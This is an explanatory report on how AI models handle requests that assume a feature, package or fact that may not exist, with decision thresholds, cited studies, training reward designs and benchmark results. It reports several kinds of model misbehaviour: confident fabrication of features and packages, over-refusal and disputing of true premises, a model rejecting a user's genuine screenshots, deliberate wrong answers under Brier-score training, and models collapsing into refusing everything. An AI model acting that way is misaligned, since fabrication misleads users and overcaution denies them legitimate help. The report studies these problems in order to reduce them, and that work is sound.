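q > W / (W + M)

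If a missed objection is four times as bad as a wrongful one (W = 1, M = 4), the threshold is 0.2. The model should object whenever it estimates more than a 20% chance that the capability does not exist, although most of its objections just above that threshold would be wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The harm from a mistake varies a great deal between requests. An invented keyboard shortcut wastes a few seconds, because the user presses the keys and nothing happens. With M = 0.5 for that request, the threshold rises to 67%. Someone who calibrates a fake glucose sensor may take the wrong dose of insulin, and with M = 99 the threshold falls to 1%. A wrongful objection can also do harm. A person who is told that an app offers no way to get their data may give up a legal right, and a small company may lose a customer without learning why.

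Obscurity also affects whether a model should object when it doesn't recognize a name. In the earlier estimates, which assumed an 87% prior chance that a capability exists, an unfamiliar mass-market product had a 75% chance of not existing, and an unfamiliar local service had a 16% chance. A model using the 20% threshold should therefore object to the product but not to the service.

### Cheaper options than guessing

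A model can also search, or give an answer that holds whether or not the capability exists. Suppose a search of the maker's documentation adds a loss of 0.2, finds 80% of real features and never reports one that doesn't exist. If the search finds nothing, the model objects or gives instructions, whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose also that a conditional answer, such as "If Soundslice has an importer, its help pages will describe it," has a loss of 0.2 when the feature exists and 0.8 when it doesn't, because the user then searches for something that isn't there. The table gives the expected loss of each option, with W = 1 and M = 4 as before.

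| Chance it does not exist (q) | Give instructions | Object | Conditional answer | Search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 3.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

With these numbers, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving instructions below about 6%, answering conditionally from there to 25%, searching from 25% to 75%, and objecting immediately only above 75%. The exact boundaries depend on losses chosen for illustration, but whenever a third option has a low loss, the model needs to be much surer before it objects outright. A search is never worthwhile if its loss exceeds 0.8, because the better of the two plain answers never has an expected loss above that.

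The simple rule also understates the expected loss from giving instructions, because a model that has never heard of a feature will probably get some of the steps wrong even if the feature exists. Suppose q = 10% and half of the model's instructions for real features are wrong, with the same loss of 4. The expected loss from giving instructions rises from 0.4 to 2.2, while the expected loss from objecting stays at 0.9. A model can therefore have good reason not to describe a feature even when it believes the feature probably exists.

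### Checks that reject true assumptions

The threshold is useful only if the model's estimate of q is reasonably accurate. Wang and colleagues found that checking for false assumptions often makes models reject true ones too. They used four sets of questions. Two contained natural questions, one from a search engine and the other from Reddit. The third contained synthetic questions, such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, and the fourth contained physician-verified questions about cancer.

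The study compared answering directly with several ways of adding a check for false assumptions. Some prompts simply told the model to look for them, while longer procedures had it list the assumptions, judge each one, and then answer. The study also tested fine-tuning and automatically optimized prompts. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5. An answer to a false-premise question earned a 5 if it clearly corrected the mistake, and an answer to an ordinary question earned a 5 if it did not dispute the question.

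In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. In an extreme example, on the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 29% of the false-premise questions and disputed none of the ordinary ones when it answered directly, without documents. When it first had to decide whether the question contained a false assumption, it fully corrected 92% but flatly disputed 94% of the ordinary questions.

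This is why plain answering scored best when Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by their 13% base rate. In the cancer example, the weighted score is about 4.6 for plain answering and 1.7 for the check. The base rate is rough, because annotators agreed on 85% of the 100 labels and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 8% to 21%.

The weighting also counts the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful. Checking looks better if missed objections are more harmful than wrongful ones, but this particular check would beat plain answering only if they were about ten times as harmful. That ratio may be realistic for some medical questions, although patients would probably stop listening to a model that disputed nearly everything they asked.

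In the full results, an optimized prompt tuned on both false-premise and ordinary questions led Gemini to fully correct 50% of the false-premise cancer questions while answering 96% of the ordinary ones without disputing them. The prompt's weighted score, averaged over the different amounts of evidence, is level with that of plain answering. The trade-off is therefore much milder when designers also penalize a check for wrongful objections.

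The main weakness was in judging the assumptions. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a correct list of the assumptions in the cancer questions, along with web search, it correctly judged 96% of the false ones but only 31% of the true ones. With reasoning turned on, it accepted only 21% of the true ones. The prompt allowed only a one-word answer, "true" or "false", so Gemini could not answer "I can't tell". Many of the questions also described a particular patient, and a web search cannot confirm what that patient's doctor said. Models seem to have labeled many assumptions false because they could not prove them.

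### How many objections would be right

Gemini did better on the synthetic questions. With web search, it judged 93.7% of false assumptions and 76.3% of true ones correctly. Suppose 1,000 people each make a request with one assumption, and 13% of the assumptions are false. At those rates, the model would object to 122 of the 130 false assumptions and 206 of the 870 true ones, so only about 37% of its objections would be right.

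| Base rate of false assumptions | Correct objections per 1,000 requests | Wrongful objections per 1,000 requests | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28 | 230 | 11% |
| 13% | 122 | 206 | 37% |
| 25% | 234 | 178 | 57% |
| 50% | 469 | 119 | 80% |

These figures are illustrative because the accuracies apply to single assumptions in a synthetic set, not to whole requests from real users. A request with several assumptions gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model judges two true assumptions independently, the chance that it rejects at least one is 42%, compared with 24% for a single true assumption.

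With M = 4, the check is worth having even though nearly two thirds of its objections are wrong, because 37% are right and the threshold is 20%. Its mistakes on the 1,000 requests would do about 239 units of harm, compared with 520 for a model that never objected. With M = 1, they would do 214 units, compared with 130. The check is worth having if a missed objection does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a wrongful one. This assumes users keep taking its objections seriously, which they might not if most of them were wrong.

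### Why another test found almost no wrongful refusals

Dasu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their programming study. The 17 models they tested wrongly refused one of 1,547 satisfiable control requests in total. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, 13% of them impossible, the models would refuse about 40 of the 130 impossible requests and perhaps one of the rest. Nearly every refusal would be right, but the models would invent an answer to about 70 of the impossible requests.

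The most likely reason for the difference is that nobody told these models to check anything. Asking a model to look for a problem apparently encourages it to find one. On the same cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of flat wrongful objections rose from zero to 94% when a prompt told it to look for false assumptions.

Familiarity probably matters too. Dasu and colleagues often made controls by replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that did the same job, and a model is unlikely to doubt a package it has seen thousands of times. The other study's synthetic questions concern less familiar facts, and Gemini flatly disputed 8% to 13% of those with true assumptions even when it was just answering. Llama 3 8B, a small model, disputed 31% when it had no documents. So the single wrongful refusal in 1,547 does not show that models would accept a real but obscure feature from a three-person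 company.

A model can also correct false assumptions without being told to look for them. With web search and no such instruction, Gemini fully corrected 82% of the false-premise questions from the search engine and 70% of those from Reddit. It treated at least 99% of the ordinary questions in both sets as ordinary. A strong model may therefore gain little from an extra check on everyday topics. Cancer questions are an exception, given the 29% result, and capability requests may be another.

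### The case for each view

People who want models to check first can point out that users usually can't tell when a model should have objected but didn't. Dasu and colleagues classed 66% of the hallucinations in their study as confident fabrications, with no caveat to prompt the user to check. A wrongful objection is easier to correct, because a user who has the menu open can reply that the option is there. This argument is weaker when users give up after one reply. It also requires a model that accepts correction, unlike the version of Gemini 3 that called Andrej Karpathy's screenshots fabricated.

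One reason to take users at their word is that about 87% of the sampled questions contained no false assumption. Another is that someone with a program open has better evidence about its menus than a model whose training ended a year earlier. It is also irritating to be told that something on your own screen does not exist. AI companies hear such complaints. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback.

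But the model can believe the user and still not know how the feature works. If a guitarist says there is an import button, the model may have no idea what happens after the click. In the best version of this view, the model accepts that the button exists and admits that it does not know the remaining steps.

Looking things up avoids choosing between the user's judgement and the model's, and it is the only option that can find a feature launched last week. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helped commercial chatbots decline to describe invented concepts. They also list limits. A search for a rare term may return a few pages, and the model may still invent the rest. A search in a language other than English may miss real things. Some hospitals and security agencies cannot let a model search at all, for privacy or safety reasons, although mistakes there can be especially serious.

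Search also did little to stop Gemini from rejecting true assumptions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of true assumptions that Gemini accepted rose with search from 74% to 76% on the synthetic set and fell from 33% to 31% on the cancer questions. Those were general web searches about facts that may not have a page of their own. Searching a package registry or a company's help site should work better for capability requests.

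People disagree partly because they have different requests in mind. Checking first makes most sense for a software package or a medical device, where a mistake can do lasting damage, while trusting the user makes most sense for a button they can see. Most other product features change often and have public documentation, so looking them up is usually better.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has passages that support each of these views. OpenAI writes, "If an instruction cannot be fulfilled, the assistant should be explicit about this." The model should then follow the rest of the request, or refuse if it cannot proceed. Under the spec, a model should also set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake.

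The same document lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from factual errors. It says models should give users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions", and it recommends clarifying questions when the right action depends on what the user meant. It also lets users easily override many of its rules, to "avoid being paternalistic".

These passages leave open how sure a model should be before it disputes what a user has said. In August 2026, OpenAI updated the document to clarify "how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The mention of unsupported premises is useful because an unconfirmed assumption calls for a different answer from one known to be false. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the published rules.

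### Five ways to answer

Suppose a user had asked in early 2025 how to import ASCII tab into Soundslice, before the importer existed. A model that doubted that the feature existed could have answered in several ways.

| Form | Example | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | "Soundslice cannot import ASCII tab." | A proof or a complete register rules the thing out | The feature is new, and the user gives up on it |
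| Statement of ignorance | "I know of no ASCII tab importer in Soundslice." | The model has only its training to go on | The user takes it for a denial |
| Conditional answer | "If Soundslice has an importer, its help pages will describe it." | The user can easily check | Invented steps follow the "if" |
| Nearest real alternative | "You can enter the tab by hand in Soundslice's editor." | The user's goal is clear | The alternative is wrong too |
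| Clarifying question | "Where did you see the import option?" | The answer depends on something only the user knows | It takes time, and an automated system may have nobody to reply |

For a model without search, "I know of no such feature" is a better default than "there is no such feature" because it remains true even if the company launched the feature yesterday. Benchmarks can discourage this weaker wording, however. On the scale Wang and colleagues used, an answer that questioned a false assumption without denying it scored 3 out of 5, even if the model had no good grounds for a denial.

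The user's reply to the clarifying question is evidence about whether the capability exists. If the user says that the option is in the toolbar, q drops sharply. If the user says that ChatGPT mentioned it, as it had in the Soundslice case, q hardly changes. If the user only repeats the question, the reply adds very little evidence.

Some ways of declining to answer leave the false assumption in place. Jung and Gonen sorted abstaining answers into types, one of which withholds the requested detail while implying that the thing exists. For example, a model might reply that an invented festival has no recorded founding date. This avoids making up a date but leaves the user believing that the festival exists.

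An alternative can mislead in a similar way if the model doesn't say that it has switched. In Jung and Gonen's example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation", an invented term, explains the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. In 13% of the hallucinations studied by Dasu and colleagues, the model solved a different task from the one requested, or dropped one of its conditions, without saying so. In 88% of those cases, the code could have run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. A developer who tested the code might well conclude that it did what they had asked.

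### Facts added to a refusal

A helpful refusal usually includes claims about real things, and the model can get those wrong too. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that had correctly declined to describe an invented concept. In 23 of them, the model added specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those answers included something false or nonexistent. That is 17.2% of the 64, but the sample is small, and the true rate could be from about 10% to 28%.

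In one case, Qwen 3 8B was asked where the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event, took place. It replied that no such event seemed to be well documented. It then made up a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that it said had briefly grounded a Delta plane. Users may be especially likely to believe such a detail because the model has just recognized a false assumption.

The model should therefore use a search tool, if it has one, to confirm that the nearest real alternative exists and does what the user needs. Without a search tool, it should suggest only an alternative it knows well, or none at all. "I know of no such crash" would have been a better answer than Qwen's.

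### A warning followed by instructions

Hedged compliance made up 19% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues recorded. The share was 4% for the two oldest models and 29% for the three with the lowest hallucination rates. The researchers suggest that models learn to notice a doubtful request before they learn to act on the doubt. The trend across all 17 models was weak, though, and the judge agreed with human labels on these finer categories only 67% of the time.

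They propose that a coding tool could withhold code whenever the model's answer includes such a doubt. Hedged compliance accounts for about 10% of all answers to the unsatisfiable requests, so a tool that caught every case would cut the hallucination rate from 54% to about 44%. Most of the remaining answers contain no warning for the tool to detect.

Another of their proposals is to ask the model whether a request is feasible before asking for the code. This fits the earlier finding that models often decline to confirm that an invented term is real, even when they would readily define it. But the same kind of prompted check made Gemini reject true assumptions. A developer who adds a feasibility question should let the model answer "I don't know" and should test the question on real but obscure packages.

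A conditional answer can look very similar to hedged compliance. One test is whether every sentence would still be true if the feature did not exist. "If Soundslice has an importer, its help pages will describe it" passes. "Soundslice may not have an importer, but if it does, click File, then Import, then ASCII Tab" fails, because the model made up the menu. The "if" applies only to whether the importer exists, and the user will reasonably take the three clicks as fact.

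A model can say no without making its answer shorter or less useful. In the programming study, the median refusal was 2,953 characters long and the median hedged answer was 3,011. The model can use that space to offer a real alternative and a way to check the name.

### Rewriting a bad answer

One request in the same study asked how to use a nonexistent npm package, @secure-io/sanitize, to clean HTML submitted by users. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, presented it as a small Microsoft library for this purpose, told the user how to install it and explained its options. Dasu and colleagues note that the invented link to Microsoft removes the reader's reason to check the registry. The code was also meant to protect an application from malicious input, so a fake package could do serious damage.

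A better answer from a model without search would be:

> I don't know of an npm package called @secure-io/sanitize, and I can't check the registry from here. I'd check who publishes it before installing it, because attackers sometimes register names like this. If your company hosts it privately, its documentation will explain how to use it. sanitize-html is a well-established public package for cleaning user-supplied HTML in Node.js. Where did you come across @secure-io/sanitize?

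The answer leaves open whether the package exists, because companies can keep npm packages private and a model cannot know about those. It gives no install command for the doubtful name, because running one is the step that could do the most harm. A model with access to the registry could replace the opening with "npm has no public package called @secure-io/sanitize" and confirm that sanitize-html is still available. If the package turns out to be real and private, the user has lost about a minute.

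## How the check could be trained

To get its models to write answers like the one about @secure-io/sanitize, an AI company would have to reward them for it. Most tests that companies use to compare models reward guessing instead. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

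Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this scoring helps hallucinations persist. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, so a company that looked only at accuracy would prefer it. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

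Before any of this scoring, models learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which already makes them prone to inventing rare facts. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues proved that the share of arbitrary facts a calibrated model gets wrong at this stage is at least roughly the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. A menu item mentioned on only one help page is a similar kind of fact.

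### Making errors cost something

The remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let c be the chance that the model's answer is right, and t the confidence above which answering should pay. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the model loses 1 point for an error, and with t = 0.8 it loses 4. The table gives the expected score for answering, which the model should compare with the zero it gets for abstaining.

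| Chance of being right (c) | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With t = 0.8, the model gives instructions only when it is more than 80% sure of them, which matches the earlier 20% threshold for objecting.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a company trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised the average score of all four models.

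Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, though. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered. This suggests the penalty has to be part of training too.

### Training with three rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

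The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If abstentions earn more than errors, they score above average in a group that contains only abstentions and errors, so they become more common. With only two rewards, +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, an abstention scores the same as an error, so training does not favor abstaining.

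Training Llama 3.1 8B on questions that came with retrieved documents cut its errors from 43.5% of answers to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The version with two rewards got more right (60.3%) but made errors on 39.5% and almost never abstained. Without documents, caution reduced correct answers somewhat. Averaged over four tests, Qwen2.5 7B's errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, while its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

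TruthRL gives every abstention the same reward, even when the model could have answered. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. With its default settings, an abstention receives about +0.47 if four other attempts were all wrong and −0.47 if all four were right. A similar rule could discourage a model from claiming ignorance of a feature it can describe correctly.

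### Adjusting to the stakes

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk, so the same penalty cannot suit questions about both keyboard shortcuts and glucose sensors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes RLEC, a method that successfully trained a single model to follow whatever accuracy target the prompt states. An earlier attempt had produced a model that behaved the same at every target.

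The RLEC paper traces the earlier failure to GRPO, which divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are errors and half are abstentions, each error is 0.5 below the average with a penalty of 1, and 2 below with a penalty of 4. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 2, so after the division an error is 1 below average in both cases, and the size of the penalty has no effect. RLEC leaves out the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, RLEC also gradually scales down the rewards at high targets during training, which doesn't change the point at which answering becomes better than abstaining.

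As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Overall, it missed the highest target by 9 points. It did much worse on the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified, where its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, while on grade-school mathematics it never fell short. Many capability requests are probably more like the obscure facts than the mathematics.

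Another way to handle different stakes is to have the model state its confidence and let software apply the threshold. But some rewards for honest confidence can encourage deliberately wrong answers. The Brier score, a common choice, gives −(1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.21 if it tries its best and honestly states 30%. It can get a higher reward, almost 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence near zero.

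*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of cheating can arise in training on practical datasets. An extra point for a right answer removes the incentive, because the honest attempt then has an expected score of 0.09 and the deliberate error still gets about 0. The paper also proves that a weighted average of the −t/(1 − t) rule over all thresholds gives a reward that models cannot game in this way. The Brier score with the extra point is one such average, with weights of 2(1 − t).

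### How a model can learn to refuse everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) showed that penalizing errors can go badly wrong. Suppose a model loses 4 points for each error, and gets 95% of the easy half of its training questions right but only 10% of the hard half.

1. At first the model answers nearly everything. It averages 0.75 points on easy questions and −3.5 on hard ones, or about −1.4 overall.
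2. Training therefore makes it less inclined to answer. The same parameters handle all the questions, so it also answers fewer easy ones.
3. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would make answering easy questions more likely again. The training signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the model answers. That product is 0.25 when P is one half but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001.
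4. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Its pull back towards answering shrinks by the same factor, so it does not rescue the model.
5. The average score rises from −1.4 towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart. A model that answered only the easy questions would score about 0.38.

Che and colleagues confirmed this with a small Qwen2.5 model on trivia questions. On 500 questions it could answer, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it still got at least 94% right. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

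TruthRL's models did not collapse. Che and colleagues point to its low penalty and suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on its training data. That seems plausible for the runs with documents, but less so for Qwen2.5 7B without documents, which got far more of the main test's questions wrong than right before training and still answered about a third of them afterwards. Another difference is that Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They did not test refusals in free text, so it is hard to say how often the collapse would occur in commercial training.

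They propose to fix this by removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and its reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with a reward for being correct. Software applies the threshold only once the model is in use. In the small model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, the confidence came from a simple classifier reading the model's internal state, and they have not tested confidence that the model states in words.

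### Teaching by example

Developers can also train a model to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. DEDUCE, a method from Wang, Sun and colleagues' *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), trains models first on examples that list the errors in a question, then on examples that plan a correction and carry it out.

On FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, Llama 3.1 8B originally accepted or ignored the false premise in 55% of cases. Plain fine-tuning reduced this to 45% and DEDUCE to 21%. For Qwen2.5 7B, both methods gave a rate of about 20%, so DEDUCE's extra steps do not always help much. These rates cover only questions that contain errors, so they do not measure objections to valid questions, which Wang and colleagues found usually come with better detection.

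Training on both true and false premises guards against this. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) did so for questions about images. One model picked out a fact from a picture, and another wrote a question that either assumed the fact or replaced it with something false. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting, correct answers and sound reasoning.

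The model's overall score for recognizing premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. It was right 86% of the time when it called a premise false, up from 84%, and 75% of the time when it accepted one, up from 71%, so it did not improve just by objecting more. But the gains are modest given that the model could see the picture and that the same automated process wrote the training and test questions. A model asked about a software feature often has no documentation to look at.

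Fine-tuning can also have severe side effects. Wei and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The model then declined 91% of grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of this training, and solved 2%, down from 83%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the correct answers, whether or not it knew them, made it invent more. Its average error rate rose from 53% to 75% when it was given no documents. A company that fine-tunes a model on its whole product manual to stop it inventing features might therefore make it invent more about other products.

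### Declining for the right reason

Rewarding a model for abstaining does not by itself teach it to explain why something cannot exist. "I don't know" gets the same reward whether the model has recognised that a requested compressor is impossible because it would have to shrink every file, or has merely found the request strange. Right and wrong explanations also get the same reward, so the training does not favour right ones.

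In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured the gap between declining and correctly explaining why, using questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 34% of them but never gave the correct reason. They then trained a small Qwen2.5 model with a reward of 0.3 for declining such a question, another 0.7 if a checking model accepted the reason, and a penalty of 1 for declining an answerable question. The table compares versions of the training, with all figures in percent.

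| Training | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined with the right reason | Wrongly declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Reinforcement only | 65 | 9 | 13 |
| Worked examples only | 52 | 37 | 17 |
| Both, no reward for the reason | 65 | 50 | 17 |
| Both, with all rewards | 68 | 55 | 20 |
| Both, no penalty for wrongly declining | 82 | 64 | 36 |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to decline but rarely to explain why, even though correct reasons were rewarded. A model that almost never gives a correct reason rarely receives that reward, so it has little to learn from. Most of the improvement in reasons came from worked examples of good explanations. The reward for reasons added only about five points.

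Training on unanswerable questions lowered accuracy on answerable ones. A version trained without the unanswerable questions answered 68% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 57% for the full version, but it declined only 4% of the unanswerable ones.

### Training data for capability requests

The design below combines parts that researchers have tested on other kinds of questions. None of the studies above trained a model on requests for product features, so the design's results could be quite different from theirs.

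Training would start with matched pairs of questions that ask about a real feature and an invented one in the same words, like the earlier pair about Soundslice imports. The real features should include obscure ones from small companies, or the model may just learn to object to unfamiliar names. A program could draft the pairs, as in *Judge Before Answer*, but someone would have to check the documentation to confirm that each invented feature was missing.

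Some training requests should include the false assumption in a routine task, since users often ask for a guide or a summary without asking about the feature. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), a study of how routine tasks suppress corrections, has prompts that could serve as a template. One is a request to summarize the educational philosophy of Stanford University's current president, Elon Musk. Each false premise comes with a short explanation of what is false, and a reviewer checks both. Trainers could use such explanations as worked examples.

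Every label would need a date and a source, because a model that memorized "Soundslice cannot import ASCII tab" would object wrongly once the importer existed. Each training request could state the current date and include the relevant help page, which would teach the model to check the page instead of memorizing the product's features. None of these studies tested dated labels. Wei and colleagues found that adding rewards based on the model's knowledge before training didn't improve their three-reward method, and they suspect that the labels became outdated as the model changed.

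The rewards could combine the penalty of 4 with the partial credit from *Abstain-R1*. The numbers are illustrative.

| Answer | Feature exists | Feature does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | +1 | (not possible) |
| Invented instructions, with or without a warning | −4 | −4 |
| "I know of no such feature", with a way to check | 0 | 0 |
| Objection with a wrong reason or none | −1 | +0.3 |
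| Objection with the right reason and a real alternative | −1 | +1 |

Let e be the chance that the feature exists, and suppose the model's instructions are right whenever it does. Instructions then have an expected score of 5e − 4, and a well-explained objection has 1 − 2e. Giving instructions scores best when e is above 0.8, objecting scores best when e is below 0.5, and saying that it knows of no such feature scores best in between. If the model cannot give the right reason for an objection, it has to be surer that the feature doesn't exist, because objecting then scores best only when e is below about 0.23.

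However, balanced pairs could teach the model to say "I know of no such feature" to everyone. If half the features are invented, a model that always gives instructions averages −1.5 points, so giving that reply every time is safer. If only 13% are invented, always giving instructions averages +0.35. The balanced pairs may therefore be better suited to the supervised stage, with a more realistic mix for reinforcement learning. Even the realistic mix would not prevent the problem if the model got many of its instructions for real features wrong.

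In an untested variant of the repair by Che and colleagues, the model would output the probability that the feature exists instead of writing instructions every time. Developers could then set a different probability threshold for each kind of request.

Scoring the alternative is also untested, and probably harder than scoring the reason. *Abstain-R1* compares each reason with a reference, but a user may have several good alternatives, and the checker would have to confirm that each suggested one exists and does what the user needs. Otherwise the reward would encourage models to invent alternatives.

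Teaching the model to search would need the most new work. TruthRL and CalibraRL supplied the documents, so their models never had to decide whether to search, where to look or what an empty result meant. Trainers could let the model search saved copies of registries and help sites as they stood on the date on each label. A small penalty for each search would discourage needless ones. The saved pages should include outdated forum posts, and some searches for real features should find nothing. If searches always found real features during training, the model would learn to treat an empty result as proof that a feature doesn't exist.

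## How to measure the check

A company that trains a model to question requests for missing features needs to know whether the model has learned to recognize those requests or just objects more often. Existing tests use unanswerable questions, nonsense prompts and tasks that an agent cannot complete. Each measures part of the skill, and a model that refused everything would score high on some of them.

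### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 sets. The unanswerable ones include questions that have false premises, lack a necessary detail, or concern events after a model's training data ends. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Llama models with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as those with 8 billion. Training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, but that figure comes from only two pairs of models, based on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. In both pairs, the reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were justified).

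Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because they found that precision was generally high, but a later run suggests that this isn't safe to assume. The run used a version of *AbstentionBench* reimplemented for Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. On a sample of 2,104 questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 66% and a precision of 54%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

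The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, may be part of the problem. It is a small model, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which include the correct label for each question along with the model's answer. When the correct label is to decline, the judge may therefore read an ambiguous reply as declining.

### What newer models have shown

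Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three models from late 2025 on parts of AbstentionBench. Their percentages for one set of questions with doubtful assumptions fit a sample of 54 false-premise questions and 46 ordinary ones, which gives these counts:

| Model | False premises missed | Ordinary questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 54 (44%) | 6 of 46 (13%) |
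| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 54 (41%) | 11 of 46 (24%) |
| Gemini 3 | 18 of 54 (33%) | 5 of 46 (11%) |

Llama 3.1 8B missed 50% of the false premises in the Inspect Evals run of the same set. Much larger and newer models did only somewhat better, and the samples are too small to rank the three models.

Gemini 3 declined only 20% of the questions about recent changes that were labelled unanswerable, and GPT-5.2 declined only 36%. These scores may be misleading. According to Inspect Evals, the original test treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those dates, a model trained on 2025 data could know the new answer and lose points for giving it.

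The finding about reasoning has held up in small open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions trailed the ordinary ones by more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning anyway. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged 24 of the questions.

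### A test made entirely of nonsense

Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2*, which he publishes on GitHub as petergpt, is closer to capability requests. It has 100 prompts that use real terminology in ways that make no sense, 40 of them about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev wrote them using 13 techniques, including asking about a plausible framework that does not exist.

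Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge each answer. Each judge gives 2 points for clearly rejecting the nonsensical premise, 1 for raising a problem but still working with the premise, and 0 for accepting it. The final score is the average of the three judges' scores.

Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reported results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting in early 2026. The share of prompts that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%.

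| Developer | Model | Clearly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
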